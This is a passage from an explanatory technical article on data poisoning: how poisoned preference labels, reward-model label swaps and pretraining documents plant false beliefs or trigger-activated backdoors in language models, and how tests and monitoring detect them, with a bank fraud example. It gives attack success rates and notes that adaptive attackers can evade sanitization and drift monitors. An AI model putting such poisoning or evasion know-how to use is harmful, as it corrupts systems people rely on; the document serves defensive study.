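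Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker. Before training, the model picked the false claim in multiple-choice questions about an invented animal 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had included the target question in the prompts. For false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still gave a 73% success rate, though the model had already picked the false answer 34% of the time before the attack.

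This last result suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. An earlier theory, which Yang, Xu and Lai recount, implies instead that an attacker must add poisoned pairs in proportion to the size of the dataset. The two are compatible if the ordinary examples have little to do with the false claim. In the simplified setting of Yang, Xu and Lai, the number of flips must be at least

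G / (2β)

where G measures how strongly the honest comparisons would pull the model away from the attacker's target. More honest data raises G only if it bears on that target, just as other payments did nothing to protect the gift-card segment.

### Weak results

The attack worked better on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. When Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the attack had almost no effect at ordinary volumes of poisoned data. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure computer code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 poisoned examples, perhaps because the model already knew how to write it. The main experiments used a training method designed for single votes. Under DPO, the reported rates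 for the invented animal were 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable, which is rather generous.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap after DPO with 10% poisoned pairs, in which the preferred answers expressed a negative view of AI. The models learned to favour the poisoned answer in nearly all the training pairs, but only partly carried this over to new prompts. DPO compares two given answers, so a model can learn to rank the poisoned one higher and still seldom write anything like it. (This experiment altered the answers as well as the preferences.)

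Random errors also do limited damage to reward models. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model based on Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 84.3% on a standard test, and 75.7% when half its training labels were random. Some of the random labels were correct by chance, so fewer than half of all labels were false.

However, accuracy can understate the damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) randomly swapped labels for two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for better and worse answers halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped. For the larger model, the gap halved at about 33%. When 30% of labels were swapped, swaps among the closest pairs nearly eliminated the gap, while swaps among the clearest pairs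 left it largely intact.

Wenbin Wu then used the smaller differences in score to choose the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks. The poisoned reward model still gave them higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

Larger language models are not reliably safer from changed preference labels. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 5% of the pairs and added a trigger to those pairs' prompts, then trained 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, measured helpfulness fell by 21% to 58%, but honesty fell by at most 12%. These results do not show how well much larger commercial models would resist.

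### Honest disagreement

False preferences are hard to spot because honest judges often disagree. Wenbin Wu reports that researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection from Anthropic. If the other 37% were the share of disputable labels in a collection of 30,000, about 11,100 labels would be disputable. An attacker's 90 flips would equal less than 1% of that number, which would normally vary by about as much through chance. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) estimates that between 15% and 42% of the labels in several open collections are noisy.

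Removing unreliable annotators can help, but it also changes whose preferences count. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistencies were also skewed in particular directions, so they would not simply cancel out. A cluster of unusual preference labels may also come from a group of people with different values.

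Asking judges to confirm their choices is not a dependable check either. Wenbin Wu had 50 people compare pairs of answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. They missed 91% of 200 such swaps, and many then justified a choice they had not made. If an attacker changed labels after the judging, the original judges could therefore approve some of the false ones.

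### When the judge is a model

Many developers now use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper and faster than human labelers. It can also make stored labels easier to check. If the owner keeps the judge's exact version, instructions and settings, rerunning it on a sample should give nearly the same choices, so many differences would suggest tampering.

That check fails if the judge is faulty. A biased instruction, a poisoned judge or a programming error can skew every label in the same direction, and asking the judge again repeats the mistake. Wenbin Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular collection of answers rated by a language model. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by inspecting the data months after its release.

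Model judges can also abandon their choices. Wenbin Wu falsely told fifteen models that they had picked the opposite answer. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When he instead described their choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds, the typical acceptance rate was 91%. Judges that work alone would not face this pressure, but if judges discuss their answers, one bad participant might change many labels.

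A model judge sometimes catches human labeling mistakes. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that differed from a model's judgments. A language model trained on the reversed labels beat its starting version in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. If the judge were poisoned, the same procedure could corrupt a quarter of the labels while appearing to correct them.

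### Poisoned pretraining documents

The 250-document backdoor mentioned earlier is a different kind of attack, because it adds text without changing any labels. It made the model produce useless text when a trigger appeared. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor during pretraining in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. Success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training text, since the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

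Pretraining does not need preference labels, because the next word in each document serves as the answer. Someone who publishes web pages that a developer later collects might be able to try poisoning the pretraining data, but a dishonest annotator could not do this by choosing the wrong answers. Checking preference labels would not reveal the poisoned documents.

For some backdoors, 250 documents are not enough. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested backdoors in agents, AI systems that act through software tools, using models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. After the later stages of training, backdoors planted with 250 documents had a 0% success rate, even with 32 attempts at each task.

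## Finding false labels before training

Before each retraining, the bank can search for labels that don't fit their records. According to NIST (2025), methods for cleaning training data rely on poisoned records typically looking different from the rest. This assumption often holds for scattered mistakes, but it is less reliable when an attacker changes many labels among similar records, because the false labels then agree with one another.

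### Disagreement with the nearest neighbours

The simplest test compares each label with the labels of the most similar records, its nearest neighbours. With k neighbours,

score = (number of neighbours with a different label) / k

Suppose a payment is labelled "legitimate", and 16 of its 20 nearest neighbours are labelled "fraud". Its score is 16/20 = 0.8. If the bank removes every record that scores above 0.5, it will remove this payment. Before finding the neighbours, the bank has to put the features on a common scale, or differences in euros could outweigh differences in hours.

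In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu used a record's neighbours to correct its label instead of removing the record. If a large enough share of the neighbours have the same label, the record gets that label. They tested this on breast-cancer records, handwritten digits (1 and 7) and emails, with 100 training records for each. An attack that changed the most harmful 20% of labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. After relabelling, the error rates were close to those without an attack.

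When there was no attack, relabelling made the models slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels. Such mistakes are most likely where the classes overlap. Paudice and colleagues also used a small trusted set to choose the number of neighbours, and a bank would have to collect such a set.

The label-comparison test is based on the expectation that harmful changes lie far from the decision boundary, among records with the opposite label. The gift-card attack doesn't fit that pattern. After the attacker's 21 changes, 101 of the 200 interchangeable purchases are labeled "legitimate" and 99 are labeled "fraud". When each purchase is compared with the other 199, a "legitimate" label differs from 99 of them (49.7%) and a "fraud" label from 101 (50.8%). With a threshold of 0.5, the test would remove all 99 remaining fraud records and keep every false label.

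### Distance from the class averages

Another test compares each record with the average of each class. Let f be a list of numbers describing a record, scaled to length one, and let μ_c be the average list for class c, scaled the same way. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives their similarity, f · μ_c, which is at most 1. Then

score = (highest f · μ_c over all classes) − (f · μ_c for the record's own label)

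If an image labelled "deer" has a similarity of 0.35 to the average deer and 0.80 to the average truck, its score is the difference, 0.45. A record that is closest to the average of its own class scores zero.

False labels also shift the averages. Dey and Islam reduce this shift by calculating each class's average, dropping the 20% of examples in the class that are furthest from it, and calculating it again. They say 20% was simply the first value they tried.

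An average describes a class poorly when the class contains several distinct kinds of example. Gift-card fraud may look nothing like the average fraud, so a correctly labelled case can get a high score. The test works best when each class forms one compact group.

### Confident learning

Confident learning compares the given labels with a model's predictions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the following procedure:

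1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the fourth, then repeat until every record has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.
2. For each class j, calculate a threshold t_j, the average predicted probability of j among the records labelled j.
3. Flag a record if its predicted probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, including its own, choose the one with the highest probability.
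4. Remove the flagged records and train the final model on the rest.

The separate thresholds help with rare classes. Suppose payments labelled "fraud" get an average fraud probability of 0.35, and payments labelled "legitimate" get an average legitimate probability of 0.99. A payment labelled "legitimate" with a fraud probability of 0.40 is flagged, although a cut-off of 0.5 would miss it.

Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had been given the broader label "projectile". The method is designed to find this kind of confusion between two classes. It assumes that the chance of a false label depends only on a record's true class. An attacker who changes only the labels of gift-card purchases breaks this assumption.

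Holding out a record keeps its own label from influencing its prediction, but the other false labels are still in the training data. In the gift-card segment, every purchase would get a fraud probability of about 0.495. Depending on the fraud threshold, the test would flag either none of the "legitimate" labels or all 101, of which 80 are correct.

### Rejecting records that do harm

The bank can also measure what a record does to the model. RONI, short for Reject On Negative Impact, trains one model with the record and one without it, then compares their mistakes on other records:

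impact = average of (mistakes with the record − mistakes without it)

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed RONI as a defence against the word-stuffed spam they had used to disable SpamBayes. For each suspect email, they drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages, trained the filter with and without the email, and repeated this five times. Every attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by an average of at least 6.8, and no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two caught all the attack emails without flagging any of the 120 ordinary ones.

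RONI failed against emails designed to get one particular future message blocked, because the harm didn't show up on the test messages. It has the same weakness with gift card purchases if the trusted records include none.

Even with the right trusted records, testing one record at a time can miss a group of false labels. Removing a single false label from the gift-card segment raises the fraud probability from 49.5% to 49.7%. The bank still approves the purchases, so each of the 21 false labels looks harmless. The bank would have to remove three together to change the decision.

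RONI is also slow because it needs at least one extra training run per record. Nelson and colleagues used very small training sets, which shorten each run and make each record's effect easier to see. Influence functions avoid the retraining, but their estimates can be badly wrong for groups of records.

### Spectral tests

Spectral tests look for a hidden group inside a class. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), the owner first trains a neural network on the suspect data. For each image, the owner then takes the numbers that one of the network's last layers produces, which are the network's internal features. Within each class, a program finds the direction v in which these features vary most and calculates

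score = ((f − class average) · v)²

The owner deletes the highest-scoring images and retrains from scratch. This should work because a network that has learned a backdoor responds strongly to the trigger, so images containing the trigger stand out from the rest of their class.

Tran and colleagues proved that this separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is a limit on the variance within each group and ε is the poisoned share. The guarantee therefore requires a larger distance when the poisoned share is smaller: about 11σ if 5% of a class is poisoned, and about 24σ if 1% is.

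The direction of greatest variation may also have nothing to do with the attack. Photographs of deer might differ mostly in their backgrounds, for example. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, correct for this ordinary variation in five steps:

1. Reduce each record's features to a smaller set of directions that still capture most of the variation.
2. Estimate the average μ and the spread Σ of the honest records, using methods that a small share of outliers can't shift much.
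3. Rescale the features to Σ^(−1/2) × (f − μ), so that honest records vary about equally in every direction.
4. Score each record by its distance from the average, giving extra weight to directions that still vary more than they should.
5. Delete the highest-scoring records, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

Suppose honest records have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poisoned records lie 5 units from the average in the second direction. That distance is unremarkable before rescaling, because many honest records lie farther than 5 units from the average in the first direction, but rescaling converts it to five standard deviations.

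In one experiment, 125 altered images planted a backdoor with a 63% attack success rate. The earlier spectral test raised the rate to 83% because it deleted clean images and left the altered ones. SPECTRE reduced it to zero, but the owner has to guess the number of poisoned records in advance. The altered images also contained a visible trigger, which is absent when an attacker changes only labels.

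### Checking labels with a model that learned them

Checking suspect labels with a model trained on them is circular. Training changes a network until records with the same label have similar internal features. If an attacker has relabelled a picture of a dog as a cat, training moves the picture's features towards those of cat pictures. Its nearest neighbours are then mostly cats, so the false label appears to fit.

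To measure how much this matters, Dey and Islam changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels using FLIP, Jha and colleagues' method for planting a backdoor by changing labels alone. In one version, the attacker wanted dogs with a faint wave pattern to be classified as cats. Dey and Islam then ran the same neighbour test on the same labels with features from three different networks.

They measured detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false label scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

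The neighbour test had an AUROC of 0.546, barely better than guessing, when it used features from the network trained on the poisoned labels. The AUROC rose to 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public encoder that turns each image into a list of numbers and was trained without the CIFAR-10 labels.

The difference might simply have meant that DINOv2 is a better network. To check, Dey and Islam trained the original type of network on the correct labels and ran the test on its features. The AUROC was 0.995. The network's design was therefore good enough, and the false labels had spoiled its features. (A real defender couldn't use this control, since anyone with the correct labels has no need to search for false ones.)

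Ranking the training images by the poisoned network's loss separated false labels from correct ones a little better, with an AUROC of 0.757. Catching 90% of the false labels this way would still have meant deleting 29,393 correctly labelled images, compared with 2,082 for the class-average test on DINOv2 features.

Changing the encoder makes some tests worse. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and checks whether either is suspicious. Among images labelled "cat", its AUROC was 0.903 with the poisoned network's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's. The test relies on structure within a class, not on whether a record resembles its label. The poisoned network creates that structure when it learns the backdoor, but there is no reason to expect it in an independent encoder's features. Spectral tests rely on the same kind of structure, which explains how SPECTRE can work on features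 with which the neighbour test fails.

CIFAR-10 is also an easy test for DINOv2, whose features classify 96.3% of the images correctly from their nearest neighbours alone. DINOv2 might do much worse on medical scans or satellite pictures. A bank has no obvious equivalent model for its payments. It could compare the payments' recorded features directly, since label flipping doesn't change them, but those features may separate fraud from legitimate payments poorly.

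### What the tests removed and what survived

Dey and Islam then deleted the flagged images, retrained the network and measured the backdoor again. They compared the trimmed class-average test on DINOv2 features with SPECTRE, which Jha and colleagues had recommended as a defense against FLIP. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
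|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Trucks as deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dogs as cats | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

For trucks, SPECTRE and the class-average test both essentially removed the backdoor. SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while the class-average test deleted 6% of the images and left a more accurate network. The class-average test brought accuracy nearly back to the 92.57% of a network trained on correct labels.

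The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SPECTRE. In their original tests, Hayase and colleagues first used the scores to find the poisoned class, then deleted images only from that class. They found the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. Dey and Islam deleted images from all ten classes, and acknowledge that SPECTRE is far more efficient when the poisoned class is known. They did not report whether the original procedure would have found that class after a FLIP attack.

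The class-average test was less successful on the harder pairs. Attack success fell from 94.7% to 24.3% for dogs as cats, from 94.4% to 24.4% for cats as dogs, and from 99.4% to 24.6% for cars as trucks. About a quarter of the attack therefore survived in each case. (Some of this is ordinary confusion: a network trained on correct labels still classed 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats.)

To see why trucks and deer were easier, Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class could take the other label without most of their neighbours having a different label. The count was zero for trucks as deer, 265 for dogs as cats, 82 for cats as dogs and 72 for cars as trucks. It didn't predict how much of the attack survived among the last three pairs, where the results were almost identical. Of the 90 possible pairs, 29 have a count of zero, but only one of those, trucks as deer, was tested,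 so it's too early to say that a count of zero means an attack will fail.

The class-average test also took less computing time. Computing the DINOv2 features took about 8% as long as training the network, and scoring all 50,000 images took under a tenth of a second. SPECTRE can start only after a network has been trained on the suspect data, so the whole process takes about two training runs.

### Better detection, weaker protection

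A higher AUROC didn't always lead to a safer network. In the next table, each test used DINOv2 features and deleted 2,728 images from the data for the dogs-as-cats attack. Average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) is high when most of the records ranked as most suspicious have false labels.

| Test | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
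| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed class averages | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

The class-average tests had the lowest AUROC but gave the best protection. Confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC but left well over twice as much of the attack in place.

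AUROC measures the whole ranking, so it can be high even when the top images, which are the ones the owner deletes, are all correctly labelled. Suppose 2,728 correctly labelled images rank above all 1,500 falsely labelled ones, and the other 45,772 correctly labelled images rank below them. The AUROC is 1 − 2,728/48,500, or 0.944, but deleting the top 2,728 images removes none of the false labels.

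Average precision is a better guide because it depends more on the top of the list. It is still imperfect: confident learning and neighbour disagreement had almost the same average precision, but their attack success rates differed by nearly 14 percentage points. Two tests can catch similar numbers of false labels and leave different ones behind, and some labels contribute more to the backdoor than others. (The smaller reversals in the table, of two or three points, could be due to chance, since results for this attack varied by about that much between training runs.)

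Removing most of the false labels can still leave a working backdoor. Neighbour disagreement caught 67.7% of the false labels in this test, which left nearly 500. In the experiments by Jha and colleagues on trucks and deer, 500 well-chosen changes were enough for an 87.2% success rate. The owner has to retrain and test the model to know whether the backdoor still works.

### Attackers who expect the test

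These results come from attackers who did not try to evade the defence. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that attackers who plan for such tests can get past many of them at once. Their poisoned records made up 3% of the data and passed tests based on neighbours, class averages, training loss and a spectral method. On one email dataset, these records raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%.

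Koh and colleagues let the attacker add whole records, which gives more freedom than changing labels, but the general lesson still applies because coordinated false labels can each look normal. Dey and Islam tried an attacker who knew the test and could change only labels. The class-average test, which had performed best until then, failed first, and switching to a different test brought no clear improvement. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a bank's labels.

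### Honest records and the review budget

All these tests also flag correct labels. In the dogs-as-cats data, the neighbour test with a threshold of 0.5 flagged 2,728 images, about 1,700 of which had correct labels. Removing these correctly labelled images did little harm because CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images of each class.

Automatic deletion works badly for fraud. Only about 1 payment in 200 was fraudulent in the earlier example of 100,000 transactions, so even a genuine fraud may have mostly legitimate neighbours. Deletion would remove the frauds that least resemble the others, including the first cases of any new type, and so train the bank's model to miss them. Relabelling them "legitimate" would be worse, since changing a label usually affects the model more than deleting the record.

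It is safer to use the scores to decide which records people should check. The number of false labels found then depends heavily on how many records they check. Dey and Islam used 1,000 trusted labels to set the neighbour test's threshold. When the test was allowed to flag 5% of correctly labelled images, it caught 81.9% of the false labels in the dogs-as-cats data, compared with 38.8% when it was allowed to flag only 2%.

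The bank should rank records separately within each class, because scores from different classes may not be comparable. When Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 images with the highest SPECTRE scores across all classes, 2,372 of the deletions fell outside the class that held nearly all the false labels, and only 23% of the false labels were caught. Making the same number of deletions inside that class would have caught about 80%.

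Checking a few records from each of many groups is also more efficient than checking payments at random. Suppose the bank can review 300 payments. If it picks them at random from all 100,000, it has about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the attacker's 21 false labels. If it checks 10 "legitimate" labels in each of 30 groups, and the gift-card segment is one of them, the chance is 91%. After finding one, it can check the rest of that group and other labels from the same source.

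Good candidates for these 30 groups are those where the share of fraud labels has changed sharply since last month or is close to the model's cut-off. The gift-card segment meets both criteria, because its share fell from 60% to 49.5%. The bank should keep some of the budget for randomly chosen records, because an attacker may know how it picks the groups. Reviewers need the original evidence, such as the cardholder's complaint.

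## Monitoring the retrained model for anomalies

Some false labels will survive any search before training, so the bank also has to test the retrained model. It can compare the new model with the old one before release and monitor it in use. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that unusual test errors reveal label flipping only after the owner has paid for the training. This hardly matters for a model that retrains in two hours, but with a very large model, the attacker's aim could be to waste the training.

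### What to compare

Some checks reveal an attack much more clearly than others. The table shows the results of seven checks on the earlier attack on gift-card purchases, which needed 21 changed labels, assuming that nothing else about the payments has changed.

| Check | What the bank needs | Result after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Trusted test set | Down 0.04 points |
| Recall for all frauds | Trusted test set | Down 24 points |
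| Recall for gift-card frauds | Trusted test set | From 100% to 0% |
| Decisions that differ between versions | Payments without labels | 200 in 100,000, all gift-card purchases |
| Share of gift-card purchases blocked in use | Payments without labels | From 100% to 0% |
| Share of "fraud" among new gift-card labels | New labels | From 60% to 49.5% |
| Old model's average loss on new gift-card records | New labels | From 0.67 to 0.72 |

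The decisions change far more than the labels do, because the old fraud probability was close to the cut-off. The bank can see this before release through a shadow run, in which the new model scores live payments but only the old model's decisions take effect. A shadow run doesn't show which model is right, so the bank also needs trusted labels to determine that.

A confusion matrix counts the test records by true label and predicted label. For the six kinds of vehicle in the vehicle-sound experiment, it would show whether a model mistakes trucks for cars or for buses, which the experiment left unclear. The pattern of errors can also suggest the kind of attack. According to *FLShield* (2023), indiscriminate poisoning generally affects every class, while targeted poisoning mainly affects one. The paper's defence therefore judges each candidate model by its worst class.

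Fraud is a single class, so the bank must also break down its results by group, such as shop type or country. It should compare label rates by source too. If one clerk closes far more complaints as unfounded than colleagues who receive the same mix of cases, someone should check that clerk's decisions.

### Why overall accuracy misses a rare class

Recall can be calculated for any class, as the share of its records that the model gets right. Overall accuracy is then an average of the recalls, weighted by the size of each class:

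accuracy = sum over all classes of (share of test set × recall)

If an attack affects only one class, with share b of the test set, the other terms stay the same and

fall in accuracy = b × (old recall − new recall) ≤ b

Suppose a trusted test set has 10,000 records, 200 of them in one class, and the old model has 90% overall accuracy and 90% recall for that class. After retraining, recall for the class falls to 70%. The model makes 40 more mistakes, so overall accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points.

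To judge whether the fall in accuracy is unusual, the bank can compare it with the standard error, the typical size of a chance variation. For an accuracy of a on n records, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). For overall accuracy, it is 0.3 points, so the fall is only 1.3 standard errors. For accuracy on the class alone, it is 2.1 points, so the fall of 20 points is about 9.4 standard errors.

When the class and the whole set start with similar accuracy, the class result stands out more by a factor of 1/√b. In this example, b is 0.02, so the factor is about 7.

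A small fall in overall accuracy becomes visible if the test set is large enough, so *Poisoned Acoustics* goes too far when it uses the same bound to argue that attacks on rare classes are "provably invisible" to anyone who monitors overall accuracy. In the example, the fall would equal three standard errors with about 50,000 test records. The study also defines b as the class's share of the training data, but the bound depends on its share of the test set, which the owner can choose. Adding a few hundred trusted records of each rare class to the test set takes much less work than testing on 50,000 records from all classes.

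### Predictions that changed between versions

The standard errors above treat the old model's accuracy as a fixed benchmark. If both models classify the same test records, the bank can compare them record by record. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls it a negative flip when the old model was right and the new one is wrong, and a positive flip when the reverse happens. If retraining only adds random variation, the two should be about equally common. A standard test, McNemar's, calculates

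z = (negative flips − positive flips) / √(negative flips + positive flips)

Suppose retraining normally produces 50 flips of each kind on the 10,000 records, and the attack adds 40 negative flips. Then z = 40/√140, or about 3.4, so the attack is visible even without separating the classes. If retraining normally produces 150 of each kind, z is only about 2.2.

The bank therefore has to know how much its predictions change without an attack. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that this is hard to measure from one test set. For one dataset and training method, the share of changed predictions varied by 5.6 percentage points depending on how the researchers divided the records between training and testing. Bagging, which combines models trained on different random samples of the data, consistently reduced the changes, but combining networks trained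 from different random starting points did not.

Checking only the predictions the old model was unsure about could miss important changes, although it would save work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied questions that one version of a language model answered correctly and the next got wrong. The old model's low confidence did not fully explain these failures, and no other single warning sign worked for every kind of task.

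Comparing each new version of a model with earlier ones has worked well in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), randomly chosen participants used their own data to compare each new version's error rates on each class with those of recently accepted versions. If the rates changed more than usual, the participants voted to reject the update and keep the old model. On two image datasets, this method detected up to 100% of backdoor attacks with a false-alarm rate under 5%, although none of the validating participants had any images containing the backdoor.

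These attackers tried to replace the shared model in a single round, which probably disturbs it more than a few false labels in a stored table would. A more recent defence, *AntiFLipper* (2025), targets label flipping itself. It also estimates accuracy for each class, because participants who train on false labels can send updates of ordinary size, and checks for unusually large updates would miss them.

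### False alarms and small groups

An attacker can target any group, so the bank will want to test many of them, and some will look suspicious by chance. If nothing has changed, the probability that a group's result falls by three standard errors or more is about 0.00135. Testing 1,000 groups therefore gives about 1.35 false alarms per retraining, or 16 a year if the bank retrains monthly.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 groups at 5%, the bank has to limit the chance for each group to 0.005%, which raises the threshold from 3 to about 3.9 standard errors. Applying the same 5% limit to a year of monthly tests raises it to about 4.5.

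The class that fell by 9.4 standard errors would still trigger an alarm, but the change in gift-card labels would not, because a fall from 60% to 49.5% among 200 records is only about three standard errors. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) applied the correction to tests that run continuously as people report harms, and found it delayed detection only modestly.

Very small groups cause more false alarms than the usual formula predicts. If a model has 90% recall and a group has 10 test records, four or more mistakes put the group's recall over three standard errors below 90%. This happens by chance 1.3% of the time, so 1,000 such groups would give about 13 false alarms instead of the predicted 1.35. The bank should calculate the exact probability for groups this small.

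Real damage can also go undetected in small groups. If recall is normally 90%, it has to fall by about 90/√n percentage points to equal three standard errors, where n is the number of test records in the group. That is 18 points for 25 records and 3 points for 900. Even a real fall of exactly that size would trigger an alarm only about half the time, because chance can make the measured fall smaller.

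Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) give an extreme example in *KAISEN*, where they tested for differences in error rates between simulated groups of patients. When they combined race with type of insurance, the smallest group had about three patients with the disease, and the smallest detectable difference was 1.02. Error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the test could not have detected any difference. Roy and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the smallest detectable difference beside every result. For groups that are too small, the bank can add trusted records, combine several months of data or merge similar groups.

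*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes a test that doesn't require a list of groups. It checks whether the relation between patients' features and the model's mistakes has changed anywhere, so it could reveal a local problem even when overall performance is stable. But according to the paper, detecting a gradual decline in a small group from limited data is still an open problem.

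Checks that need no labels can give false alarms too. The population stability index (PSI) is a common way to compare this month's mix of features or model scores with an earlier one. It sorts values into bins and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over the bins, often with an alarm level of 0.2. With ten bins and n new records, chance alone gives an average of about 9/n. For 50 records that is 0.18, just below the alarm level.

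Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on income records that had not drifted. The population stability index (PSI) gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, and on 1.6 days with 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave false alarms on an average of fewer than 0.5 of the 30 days.

The study's tables give identical figures with and without the Bonferroni correction, although Singh also says the correction substantially reduced false alarms. The software may already have been correcting for multiple tests, since testing 14 independent features at the 5% level without correction should have given alarms on about 15 of the 30 days.

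### Slow changes

If a clerk spreads label changes over many months, each new model may differ only slightly from the last. The bank should therefore also compare new models with a fixed reference from a period it trusts. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small falls over time:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + μ − mᵢ − k), with an alarm when Cᵢ exceeds h

Here mᵢ is the latest result, such as this month's recall, and μ is its normal average. The allowance k stops small random falls from adding up, and h is the alarm threshold.

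Suppose the bank independently checks 225 frauds a month. Monthly recall normally averages 90%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, and an attack permanently lowers the average to 88%. If the bank raises an alarm only when a single month's recall falls three standard errors below normal, the alarm will take 44 months on average. With k = 1 point and h = 8 points, the cumulative sum grows by about 1 point a month and triggers an alarm after about eight months. Without an attack, false alarms occur about once every 28 years.

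In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of chart on 200 simulated batches of 1,000 mammograms. Halfway through, they added 30 percentage points to the share of images from a group that the model handled poorly. The chart detected the fall in recall quickly, with few false alarms. The change was large and sudden, though, and the researchers tuned k for the simulation.

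Roy and colleagues ran a harder test, with 48 simulated streams of patients in batches of 1,200. They set the alarm threshold at four, six or eight times the normal standard deviation.

| Threshold | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 batches | 59 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 batches | 27 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 batches | 11 |

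The researchers generated the patient data with three different random seeds. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A threshold that suits one bank's customers may therefore fail at another bank, or at the same bank after its customers change.

Neither study changed any training labels, so the detection rates may not apply to poisoned models. An attacker who knows about the chart can also limit the damage to a permanent fall of less than k, which never builds up steadily in the CUSUM total. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) tested a CUSUM on training data for models that predict the results of an agent's actions. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the CUSUM detected aggressive poisoning but became much less reliable when the attacker limited how unusual the data looked.

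### Attack, drift or chance

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not why. The US National Security Agency (NSA) lists maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks, and telling them apart takes further investigation.

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested drift alarms on five models that learned continuously from the network traffic of internet-connected devices. They changed between 20% and 100% of the labels. No alarm coincided with a changed label, and one model raised 13 alarms both when no labels were changed and when 40% were. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that an alarm is not proof of an attack.

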